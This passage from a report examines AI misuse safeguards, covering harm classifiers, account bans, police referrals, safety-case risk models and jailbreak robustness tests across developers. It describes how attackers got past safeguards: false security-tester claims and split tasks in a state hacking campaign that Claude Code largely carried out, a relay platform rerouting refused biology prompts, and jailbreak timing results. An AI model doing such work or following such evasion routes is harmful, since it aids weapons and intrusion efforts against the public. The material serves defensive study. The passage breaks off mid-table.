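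### What the blunt requests leave out

The harmful requests in BELLS-O are meant to be easy to recognise. One CBRN sample is a direct request for instructions on creating a deadly biological weapon. Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline cases, so the test doesn't measure performance on polite, technical questions that both a vaccine developer and an attacker might ask. They also excluded attempts spread over several turns. An attacker who needs weeks of help would presumably use both borderline questions and multi-turn conversations.

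The harmless requests are also easy, because they cover everyday subjects and were chosen to be clearly innocent. They therefore give little idea of how often these systems would block a virologist's legitimate requests.

There are also too few of them. If a classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless requests, the chance that it flags none of *n* such requests is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this comes to about 5%. A perfect score on 300 harmless requests is therefore good evidence only that the false-positive rate is below about 1%, and the more cautious interval that Waibl and colleagues use extends to 1.3%. Anthropic's 0.05% is twenty times lower than 1%. To demonstrate a rate that low, a classifier would have to process about 6,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

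Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300, but that result is consistent with it being as precise as Anthropic's system or twenty times less precise. This difference might not matter much for scams, but it could determine whether anyone can review all the flags for weapons.

Attackers also disguise their requests, and specialised products did badly when Waibl and colleagues tested them on this. Every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. One of them, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. Such detectors apparently respond mainly to a request's unusual form rather than its content. General language models did better, with a median false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for the dedicated detectors.

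Classifiers may also be less robust to attack when the potential harm is most serious. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that most open moderation models were weaker under attack on a set of catastrophic-misuse requests than on a general set.

### Training on one harm and catching another

In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) tested whether learning about one harm helps a classifier catch another. They trained open-weight Qwen3 models on synthetic conversations, asking only whether each one involved a cyberattack. The models then also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, although the question still mentioned only cyberattacks. Across their experiments, training helped most when the new task was similar to the one the models were trained on.

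So transfer between harm categories happens in classifiers, much as it does in refusal training. Whether that is desirable depends on the company's rules. Martin and Roger treat it as a failure because the models had begun to judge harm in general instead of the specific question they were given. A company that wants broad coverage may not mind. But a company with separate rules for prohibited attacks and permitted security research needs a classifier that follows those rules, and one that detects danger in general will blur the distinction between the two.

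Martin and Roger largely fixed the problem with further training on following instructions, though this slightly reduced accuracy on cyberattacks. A developer who trains for precise categories may therefore lose some of the accidental protection.

Cyberattacks and chemical harm are also fairly similar, since in both cases the user wants dangerous practical help. The experiment doesn't show that a classifier trained on slurs or nudity would learn to recognise a step in making a pathogen, and the weaker transfer between distant tasks gives some reason to doubt that it would.

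### What a company can reuse

The methods for running a classifier carry over best from one kind of harm to another. Checking an answer as the model writes it, screening with little computing before looking more closely, and using probes to read the model's internal states all work the same way whatever the harm. Anthropic applies these methods to CBRN weapons and Google to cyberattacks, and Kramár and colleagues expect many of their findings to hold for other kinds of misuse. Once a company can run one probe, adding a second takes almost no extra computing because both use the same internal numbers.

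Each additional classifier brings more false alarms. Ten classifiers that each wrongly flagged a different 0.05% of harmless requests would together block 0.5% of them. A company will tolerate only so many of these mistakes, so a team that adds a weapons classifier has to share that limit with the teams working on everyday abuse.

Developers can also reuse much of the process for producing training data. They write rules, have a model generate examples that follow and break them, vary the wording, train and test the classifier, and repeat. Anthropic describes the method as adaptable to any topic and used chemical weapons for its public demonstration. A company that already does this for harassment has the software and working habits to do it for biological weapons.

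It will still lack the rules and the people who can write them. Google needed cybersecurity experts to label both its attacks and its hard negatives. OpenAI used trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology to help create and check its evaluation data. Waibl and colleagues could build a good test of ordinary moderation without such experts. They checked that their examples of harmful answers were coherent and openly harmful, but not whether the instructions in them were correct, a check they considered outside their expertise and unnecessary for their purpose. A weapons classifier does need that check, because instructions that don't work don't help an attacker.

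Thresholds also have to be set separately for each harm, and a low overall refusal rate can hide a higher rate for some users. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted their probe and their separate classifiers to the same refusal rate, 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe still raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests, so a chemist might have noticed a difference between the two that most users would not.

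## Account monitoring, bans and referrals

When a classifier blocks an answer, the person who asked can reword the question, open another account or try another company. Trust-and-safety teams met this problem long before chatbots existed, because blocking a message does little to deter spammers and fraudsters. The teams learned to act against accounts and the people behind them, as well as messages. This part of a safeguard system probably carries over best from everyday abuse to catastrophic misuse, since much of it works without knowledge of what the conversations are about.

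### From a signal to a ban

An investigation may start when a classifier flags several conversations on one account, a new customer's payment card matches a banned customer's, or another company sends a tip. Investigators then look for related accounts, which may share a card, a device or a network address. They review the activity to work out what the user was doing, and decide whether to warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. In serious cases the company also reports the user to the authorities and alerts other companies.

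Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the company's process in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Attributing activity means establishing who is behind it, as far as the evidence allows. Strengthening means using the findings to improve classifiers and rules. For example, Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those it could document in enough detail. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differed from the rest in how they coordinated AI across an operation, and no longer in technical skill. The company then extended its probes to look for the risky behaviour it had found.

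One team at Anthropic applies this sequence to very different harms. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers cyber operations, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, which means covertly copying a model by training another on its answers.

Some of the same resellers supplied access to Claude in the fraud cases and the biology cases. A studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. It got access through resellers that rotate accounts and hide where their customers are. Some of the virologists in the report also used resellers. Anthropic often removes such accounts with general tools for detecting account abuse, so the same rule for detecting fake accounts can cut off both a romance scammer and a virologist.

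### Combining weak signs

Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but that the safeguards worked less well when the developer spread the work over later, smaller sessions. A Russian buyer of restricted goods asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, each ordinary on its own. In the dating-app case, the instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed that the users were paying to talk to what they thought were real people.

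Someone who can see an account's whole history can add up signs that prove little separately. If the signs are independent, the calculation is

odds of misuse after = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

where each *L* is how many times more common a sign is among misusers than among other users. Suppose that one account in a million belongs to someone working on a weapon. Persistent questions about one pathogen might be 1,000 times more common among such accounts, which only raises the chance to about one in 1,000. If the user also hides their location (10 times more common) and shares a payment card with a banned account (50 times), the chance rises to about one in three. These numbers are invented, but a one-in-three chance clearly justifies having a biologist read the account, and a one-in-1,000 chance might not.

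Warning signs on an account are often related. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, so a scientist there who wants to use it has to hide their location and will probably also use a throwaway email address and a reseller. Treating these as three separate pieces of evidence of weapons work would make an ordinary chemist look dangerous. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with state institutions in adversarial countries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

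### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had published such evidence before. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

| Research | What the biology classifier did | What Claude helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing research documents |
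| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Study design, data analysis and editing |
| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Allowed it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| A collection of animal venom molecules | Largely allowed it | Building the collection and a system for designing new molecules |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Largely allowed it | Several research projects and their progress reports |

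The chikungunya case is the best argument for investigating even when a classifier works. The classifier blocked every exchange about the grant, and a company that looked only at blocked requests would have counted this as a success. Anthropic's investigators looked further because the work was planned for a military research institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used an arrangement under which conversation content isn't stored. It also sent a competitor's model prompts that Claude would refuse.

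In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. It had also changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models. Before releasing this change, the developer ran a test that failed if a prompt of the kind Claude rejects reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

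The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All of this work took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers on stronger models blocked it. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical. It sees the five cases together as evidence that state-linked researchers want to use its models and know how to get around its controls, not that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

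Anthropic's estimate of limited uplift is only partly reassuring, because the company made the estimate itself and based it on a researcher who had only weak models. In the orthopoxvirus case, Opus 5, a much stronger model, supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. Anthropic gave no comparable estimate of how much that helped, but says the help across its dual-use cases ranged from sorting documents to real acceleration of research.

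The classifier is designed to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so it let the venom and toxin projects through. Those projects were run by experienced researchers working on new molecules that could become painkillers or poisons. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the agents vague in progress reports. An investigator would notice that request, but a filter that looks for dangerous instructions would probably not flag it.

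Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for breaking its rule on supported countries. The rule has nothing to do with biology, so Anthropic did not have to decide whether the research was acceptable. A scientist doing identical work in Boston would not have broken it. Enforcement in these cases therefore relied heavily on ordinary tools for finding accounts with false locations, and it is unclear how well Anthropic would handle misuse by someone who lives in a supported country and pays with their own card.

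### A hacking campaign caught partway

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer networks. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

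The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split each attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate. This got them past Claude's refusals for long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second, faster than any human team could type.

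Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and authorities. But a handful of intrusions had already succeeded, and banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder who is already inside a network. There is also evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams.

A fraud team would probably be satisfied with stopping a campaign after a handful of its 30 attempted break-ins had succeeded. The same result would be terrible if those break-ins had been at power companies and the attackers had wanted to cause a blackout.

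Biological work is slower, which gives investigators more time but less to notice. Thousands of messages over several weeks is a lot for a casual user, but a scientist with a deadline could easily send as many.

Attribution is also getting harder. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen lone individuals, criminals and state services run largely automated attacks of this kind. Investigators can no longer treat a sophisticated operation as a sign that a state is behind it.

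### Banned users who come back

Redwood Research's scheme for catching bioterrorists relied on permanent bans. An attacker who needs 100 queries, each with a 5% chance of detection, will lose only about five accounts if they can open a new one after every ban. A ban therefore protects the public only if the company can recognise the returning user.

Organised users plan for bans. Operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned that pool, they quickly moved their traffic to another. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and had built an offline simulation toolkit before it lost its accounts. The ban stopped further help from Claude, but the group kept what it had made.

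The best evidence about terrorists' use of AI comes from interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. Antonia Juelich, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted the interviews and published the results on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that, in 57 face-to-face conversations, the former members told her both main factions had used AI to support weapons work, plan attacks and review them afterwards. The tools they named were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

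Both factions had set up special units to use these tools. The units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from contacts linked to Islamic State, and took questions from commanders. When a chatbot refused a request, trained members tried to get around it or asked outside trainers for help. When a company blocked an account or it became risky to use, they moved to another.

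Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she doesn't claim that it enabled any attack the group couldn't have carried out otherwise. Her evidence is former members' recollections, and she didn't test their methods against the latest safeguards. The group's use of AI was also conventional, although some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons. But account enforcement at six providers evidently did not keep the group from using chatbots, even though every trust-and-safety team already tries to prevent support for terrorists.

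Terrorist groups can fall between content moderation and work to prevent catastrophic misuse. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban terrorist use in their policies, but none of their frontier safety frameworks treats terrorism as a separate risk area. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists only as people who might seek CBRN weapons. A bomb-maker's account may therefore go to a team that mainly judges extremist content, while the team with weapons experts focuses on users with expertise in virology.

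### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, the broadcaster DW reported. Six of the victims were at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned it for breaking the usage policy but found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referring a case to police. After the killer's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return.

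British Columbia has since sued OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The province alleges that the reviewers considered the user a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that the company's leaders declined. OpenAI had not responded to the complaint when the report was published, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised for not alerting the police. Whether a referral would have prevented the shooting is unknown.

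According to OpenAI, the first half of its enforcement process worked. Its system flagged the user, people read the conversations and the company closed the account. But the company failed to link the user's second account to the first, and the ban did nothing to reduce the danger to people outside ChatGPT.

OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria. O'Leary wrote that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a conversation, and that OpenAI would refer the same account today. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no baseline, so it's unclear from the figure whether the new criteria changed much.

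OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of child abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, between January and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. That is roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of police referrals. US law requires companies to report apparent abuse material they find, and a reviewer can usually see what an image depicts. For a referral about future violence, the company has to predict someone's intentions, and it mostly decides for itself when to make one.

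Lowering the threshold has drawbacks. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people discuss violence in fiction, history and the news. Some people also tell a chatbot about thoughts they would never act on. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (the tactical advice is an allegation), Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that only patterns across several sessions can identify a credible threat. In the same article, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma contrasts AI companies with therapists, who have strict legal duties and training in assessing threats. She also warns that monitoring tools could flag minority groups disproportionately.

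Canada is still deciding what to require of chatbot companies. Geist (2026) objected to using an earlier online-harms bill to make companies report more from private chats, in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*. A newer bill would require chatbot companies to be transparent about their reporting thresholds in crises, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*.

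### Slow weapons research and the imminence test

A threshold based on imminent violence works poorly for weapons research. Someone months away from producing a pathogen may not have chosen a target or date, and may never mention an attack. None of the five scientists in Anthropic's biology cases would have met a test of credible and imminent planning.

The size of the possible harm also matters. A 20% chance that a user will kill five people is one expected death. A one-in-100,000 chance that a user will kill a million people is ten expected deaths, but no police force would treat that user as a credible threat. If companies reported everyone at that level of risk, they would report about 100,000 innocent people, many of them biologists, for every real attacker.

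Imminence matters in ordinary police referrals because there is only time for an emergency response. Suspicious research that proceeds slowly leaves time for smaller steps, so lowering the threshold for calling the police would not help much. A company can ask the user about the purpose of the work, check with their institution, move the account to a weaker model, or have a biologist read the whole account history. It can then refer the few cases that still look bad to a government biosecurity unit, which is better able to judge a virology project than a local police station.

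Anthropic already shares some findings with government authorities when no attack is imminent. This is closer to how computer-security companies report foreign hackers than to how a platform reports a threat against a school. It also avoids relying on local police, who, for several of the scientists, answer to the government that was paying for the research.

### Checking who the customer is

Fraud teams try to avoid the need for some investigations by checking customers before they can do damage. Banks call this "know your customer". They confirm a customer's identity, ask what the account is for, and look more closely if later activity doesn't match the answer. AI companies can use the same procedure to decide who gets access to a model's most dangerous abilities.

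Anthropic concluded from its venom and toxin cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably tell what an expert intends. It wants evidence about the account and the institution, and enough stored data to notice misuse later. But some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations, so the company can't search them for patterns. The chikungunya platform used such a service.

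Anthropic's report offers a little evidence that restricted access helps. None of the biological or cyber misuse it describes involved Mythos, the version for vetted users, or Fable, the public version with stricter safeguards. But Mythos had far fewer users than the models that people misused, and both Mythos and Fable were available for only part of the eight months the report covers.

Identity checks can also give false confidence, because an attacker can take over a legitimate account. In one of the cyber cases, hackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A check at sign-up would not have caught them, because the account belonged to a legitimate company. This is one reason for OpenAI to keep monitoring users after vetting them.

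The virologists present the opposite difficulty, because some of them really did hold posts at the institutes they would have named. A fraud team checks whether customers are genuine, and these scientists would often pass. Deciding whether to help a genuine virologist at a military institute enhance a virus requires judgement about biosafety and foreign policy. The fraud team's software can check the scientist's passport and institutional email address, but somebody else has to decide which institutions to trust and for what.

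### Sharing warnings between companies

Companies already exchange hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known child abuse images. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a similar database for terrorist content. A hash is easy to share because it identifies a file, not a person, and a match means the same thing on every platform.

Warnings that a user may be working on weapons have none of these advantages. A warning such as "This user asked detailed questions about a virus and hides their location" contains personal information about someone who is probably innocent. Another company can't act on it without knowing the context, and can't match it to an account unless the user has left the same traces on that company's service. The most useful details might also reveal how someone got past a safeguard, or include dangerous biological information.

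The potential benefit is still large because, as RAND points out, some activity looks suspicious only when companies combine what they know. Suppose again that one user in a million is working on a weapon, and that three companies each have evidence that is 100 times more common among such users than among others. Alone, each company would put the chance at about one in 10,000 and do nothing. If the evidence is independent and the companies pool it, the chance rises to about one in two.

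The chikungunya platform was divided in this way. Anthropic could see the prompts that Claude refused, while the competitor received prompts without necessarily knowing that Claude would have refused them. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a second provider's model to suggest replies and a third kind of model to create images. Anthropic told the other providers what it had found, but only after an investigation. A warning that arrives weeks later mostly helps with the next case, whereas hash matching can stop an upload before anyone sees it.

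Heath notes that the GIFCT database covers pieces of content but not signs that someone is misusing a model. He proposes a permanent channel for AI companies, platforms and governments to collect reports of terrorist misuse, check them and send the results to members. It would include patterns of jailbreaks and misuse as well as hashes. Computer-security companies have shared warnings this way for years. A version for biology would need members who can assess the science, and it would need rules about what they may disclose about users. Without such rules, a company could spread a false suspicion across the industry, and a scientist might lose access to every major model at once without learning why.

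### Copied and downloaded models

None of these measures affects models that people run on their own computers, and some users combine such a model with a hosted one. A military researcher in China who built targeting software with Claude also ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude, and Anthropic's ban applied only to Claude.

Account enforcement can still slow the spread of dangerous abilities to such models. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges in which operators linked to Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic's research found that a model trained on another model's answers can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when those answers contain little about either subject. The new model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Closing fraudulent accounts may therefore help biosecurity even if the fraud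 analysts never read a conversation about biology.

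## Testing safeguards across harm categories and developers

Trust-and-safety teams and the teams that guard against catastrophic misuse both test how well refusal training, classifiers and account bans work, but they measure different things. Outside testers have also attacked a single model across several harm categories and used the same attacks on several companies' models. Their results are among the most direct evidence on whether protection against one kind of harm carries over to another.

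### What moderation teams measure

A platform can estimate how much prohibited content its users see by having reviewers label a random sample of views. The prevalence is the share of views that showed prohibited content. If 5 of 10,000 sampled views did, the prevalence is about 0.05%.

The team also measures the precision and recall of its removals. Precision is the share of removed items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system caught. Users also help identify errors when they report what the system missed or appeal the removal of something harmless.

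These measures work badly for weapons. Suppose again that ten of a service's 100 million daily conversations are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has about a one-in-1,000 chance of including any of them, so the measured prevalence will almost always be zero. Complaints would be misleading, because an attacker who gets useful help has no reason to complain, while a virologist whose question the system blocks does. Nearly all complaints would therefore come from people who want looser safeguards.

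Public incidents give a similarly lopsided picture. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents involving AI systems and collected 68 conversations in which a chatbot misbehaved. In almost 90% of the incidents analysed, reputational damage was the main harm to the company running the chatbot. More than a third involved false or invented information, and only 15% came from deliberate abuse. None of the paper's ten hazard categories is specifically about weapons or cyberattacks. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that relying on public reports probably inflates the share of reputational damage. Still, a company that set its priorities from such records would focus mostly on protecting its reputation.

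Scale AI's *Fortress* comes closer to testing safeguards against both reputational harm and catastrophic misuse. It contains more than 1,000 expert-written prompts designed to get past safeguards in three areas: weapons, political violence and terrorism, and crime and financial fraud. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart, so a model gets one score for dangerous answers and another for needless refusals. But Fortress scores single answers, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could keep getting past safeguards throughout a long project.

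### What tests for catastrophic misuse measure

Tests for catastrophic misuse usually start with the safeguards switched off. If the unguarded model can't give meaningful help with a weapon, it is safe in that respect even if its filters are poor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this argument an inability safety case. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the safety case has to rest on its safeguards instead. Everyday moderation has no such stage, because any modern chatbot can write an insult or a plausible scam.

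Developers also have to estimate what a model's abilities would mean in practice. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could help attackers enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. It called its estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

Testers then attack the safeguards. A company would learn very little from whether they succeed, because AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. AISI therefore also records how long its experts needed. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Davies (2025) admits that this is a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and a jailbreak that took hours to find may take a second person minutes to copy.

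A large developer may run both kinds of test on the same model. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI ran general safety evaluations on it and arranged targeted red-teaming of its biology and cyber capabilities, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

It isn't obvious whether seven hours of expert effort is enough, though it sounds better than ten minutes. One way to decide is to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

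Experts on the threat first write a representative set of requests that a malicious user would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers, and the company pays them well if they succeed. For each tester, the company plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards, then combines these curves into a general trend.

The company uses the trend to estimate the expected damage per year:

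risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*a* is the number of attempts a year, and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The company calculates the risk for a world without its model and for a world with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

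Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers make the same requests whether or not there are safeguards, but that safeguards slow them down. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs *r* answers, the work takes *r*/*Q* days on an unguarded model. On a guarded one it takes

*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)

days, where *E*(*r*) is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards. The chance of success after this longer period is the same as it would have been after the shorter one.

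As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 people a year attempt an attack, that each needs 300 answers and gets ten a day, and that anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success.

| Illustrative case | Time needed | Attackers willing to spend it | Expected successes a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI model | 180 days | 1% | 0.02 |
| Model without safeguards | 30 days | 50% | 1.0 |
| Model with safeguards | 90 days | 5% | 0.1 |

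The unguarded model adds 0.98 expected successes a year, and the guarded one adds 0.08. The safeguards reduce the risk here because most attackers give up, although no request becomes impossible.

An attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once. If that takes seven hours, the 300 answers take 30 days and seven hours, and the expected number of successes goes back to almost one a year. Protection then depends on how the company responds after the jailbreak is found. In the hypothetical system, the company retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, pays people who report them, and buys cheap ones on black markets. If this forced the attacker to spend seven hours finding a new jailbreak on each of the 30 days, the extra work would come to 210 hours.

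Account bans need a separate test, because constantly banning the red team would make its results erratic. In the main test, the company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A different team measures how long a banned person needs to get a new account past the identity checks. Fraud investigators may already have a good estimate, and they could provide it without knowing any biology.

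Testing continues after release, since millions of users may find what a small team missed. The company promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month, if necessary by restricting access to the model. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to check whether a month is fast enough. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because novices needed that long to make progress, but a month would be far too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

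The finished safety case has to establish that the model adds to the risk only by helping novices along the route the company studied, that the tests don't overstate the safeguards, and that the safeguards stay in place. The claim about novices may be especially hard to defend, because the five biology cases that Anthropic published involved experienced scientists, whom this risk model leaves out.

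Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack or how patient they will be, and the method suits harms that take many requests better than those that take a few. The method's main advantage over a record of incidents is that the company can use it before anything has gone wrong. It also shows which assumption to change when new evidence comes in, such as a faster jailbreak or a quicker way around bans.

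### Five hours for biology and ten minutes for other harms

Davies gives the clearest comparison of harm categories within a single model. His team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. He attributes the thirtyfold difference to the developer's deliberate investment in protecting a subset of requests.

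This also explains how a model can pass one set of tests and fail another. A developer may truthfully report strong results on weapons-related tests when it releases a model, and users may post toxic answers from it the same day. People who see only the posts will underestimate the model's protection against biological misuse, but they will overestimate its protection against other harms if they see only the developer's results.

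AISI also compared two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse alone. Experts needed about ten minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards, using a jailbreak that was already public. The later system took them more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times as much effort. AISI attributes the increase to safety training, real-time monitoring, and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

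AISI found only a weak correlation between how capable models are and how well they resist attacks. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with their robustness in a public attack competition. R² was 0.097, meaning capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. The competition covered many kinds of malicious request, so this result doesn't isolate weapons. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become more robust simply by becoming more capable.

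The comparison within one model is evidence against transfer in both directions. The other categories took ten minutes to break, so any general protection from everyday safety work can't account for most of the five hours that biology took. The work on biology didn't carry over to the other categories either, or they would also have taken hours.

Evidence from one model is limited. AISI suggests that biological misuse may be easier to defend against than some other categories, because it has fewer legitimate uses and a company can block more without annoying customers. Some monitors also cover only one category by design. The developer might have been able to protect the other categories equally well with little effort, but decided that they didn't justify the false alarms. Even so, someone would have had to decide to protect them and do the work.

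The figures also measure how well safeguards resist experts. Everyday refusal training may stop many people who simply ask for something dangerous, and it may be part of the reason that even the weakest categories took ten minutes to break. Davies does not say which other categories his team attacked, so some may have been closer to cyberattacks than to hate speech.

AISI's later results fit the same pattern. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. That spring it tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The Decoder reports that testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in OpenAI's set. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

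Six hours is close to what the better biology safeguards withstood in 2025. This suggests that cyber protection improves when a company works on it specifically, though the models and test conditions differ too much for a firm comparison. Even the best-protected category isn't safe from persistent experts. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reporter describes watching AISI staff get an unnamed leading chatbot to give detailed instructions for producing anthrax.

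### When the type of test changes the ranking

Test results can vary with the attack method as well as the harm category. Cisco, the networking company, attacked 15 closed models from five developers, using both single prompts and conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. The models ranked differently under the two methods, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

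OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on only a few per cent of the single prompts but on nearly 25% of the attacks that ran over a conversation. The failure rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate of any model in conversations, about 8%. For more than half of the models, the two failure rates differed by at least 15 percentage points.

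Settings also made a large difference. Grok 4.1 Fast failed 88% of the longer attacks in its default mode and roughly half as many with its reasoning mode on. Someone testing one mode could therefore reach a very different conclusion about the model from someone testing the other.

Testing a safeguard with a single prompt simulates a bored user looking for something shocking to post reasonably well, but it poorly simulates a person with a plan, who will presumably try again. A company can therefore have an excellent record against bored users, measured honestly and on a large scale, and still be exposed to people who persist.

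### Four companies under the same attacks

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI tested four companies' models in the same way in June and July 2026. The main comparison covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from the company now called SpaceXAI.

Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 each on chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests whose content is dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half were less technical but plainly malicious.

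They then tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques. A program chose 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They first tested each combination on a small sample of requests, then tested only the ones that did well on a larger sample. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for an area if it worked on at least 75% of that area's 72 requests.

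| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random choice | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
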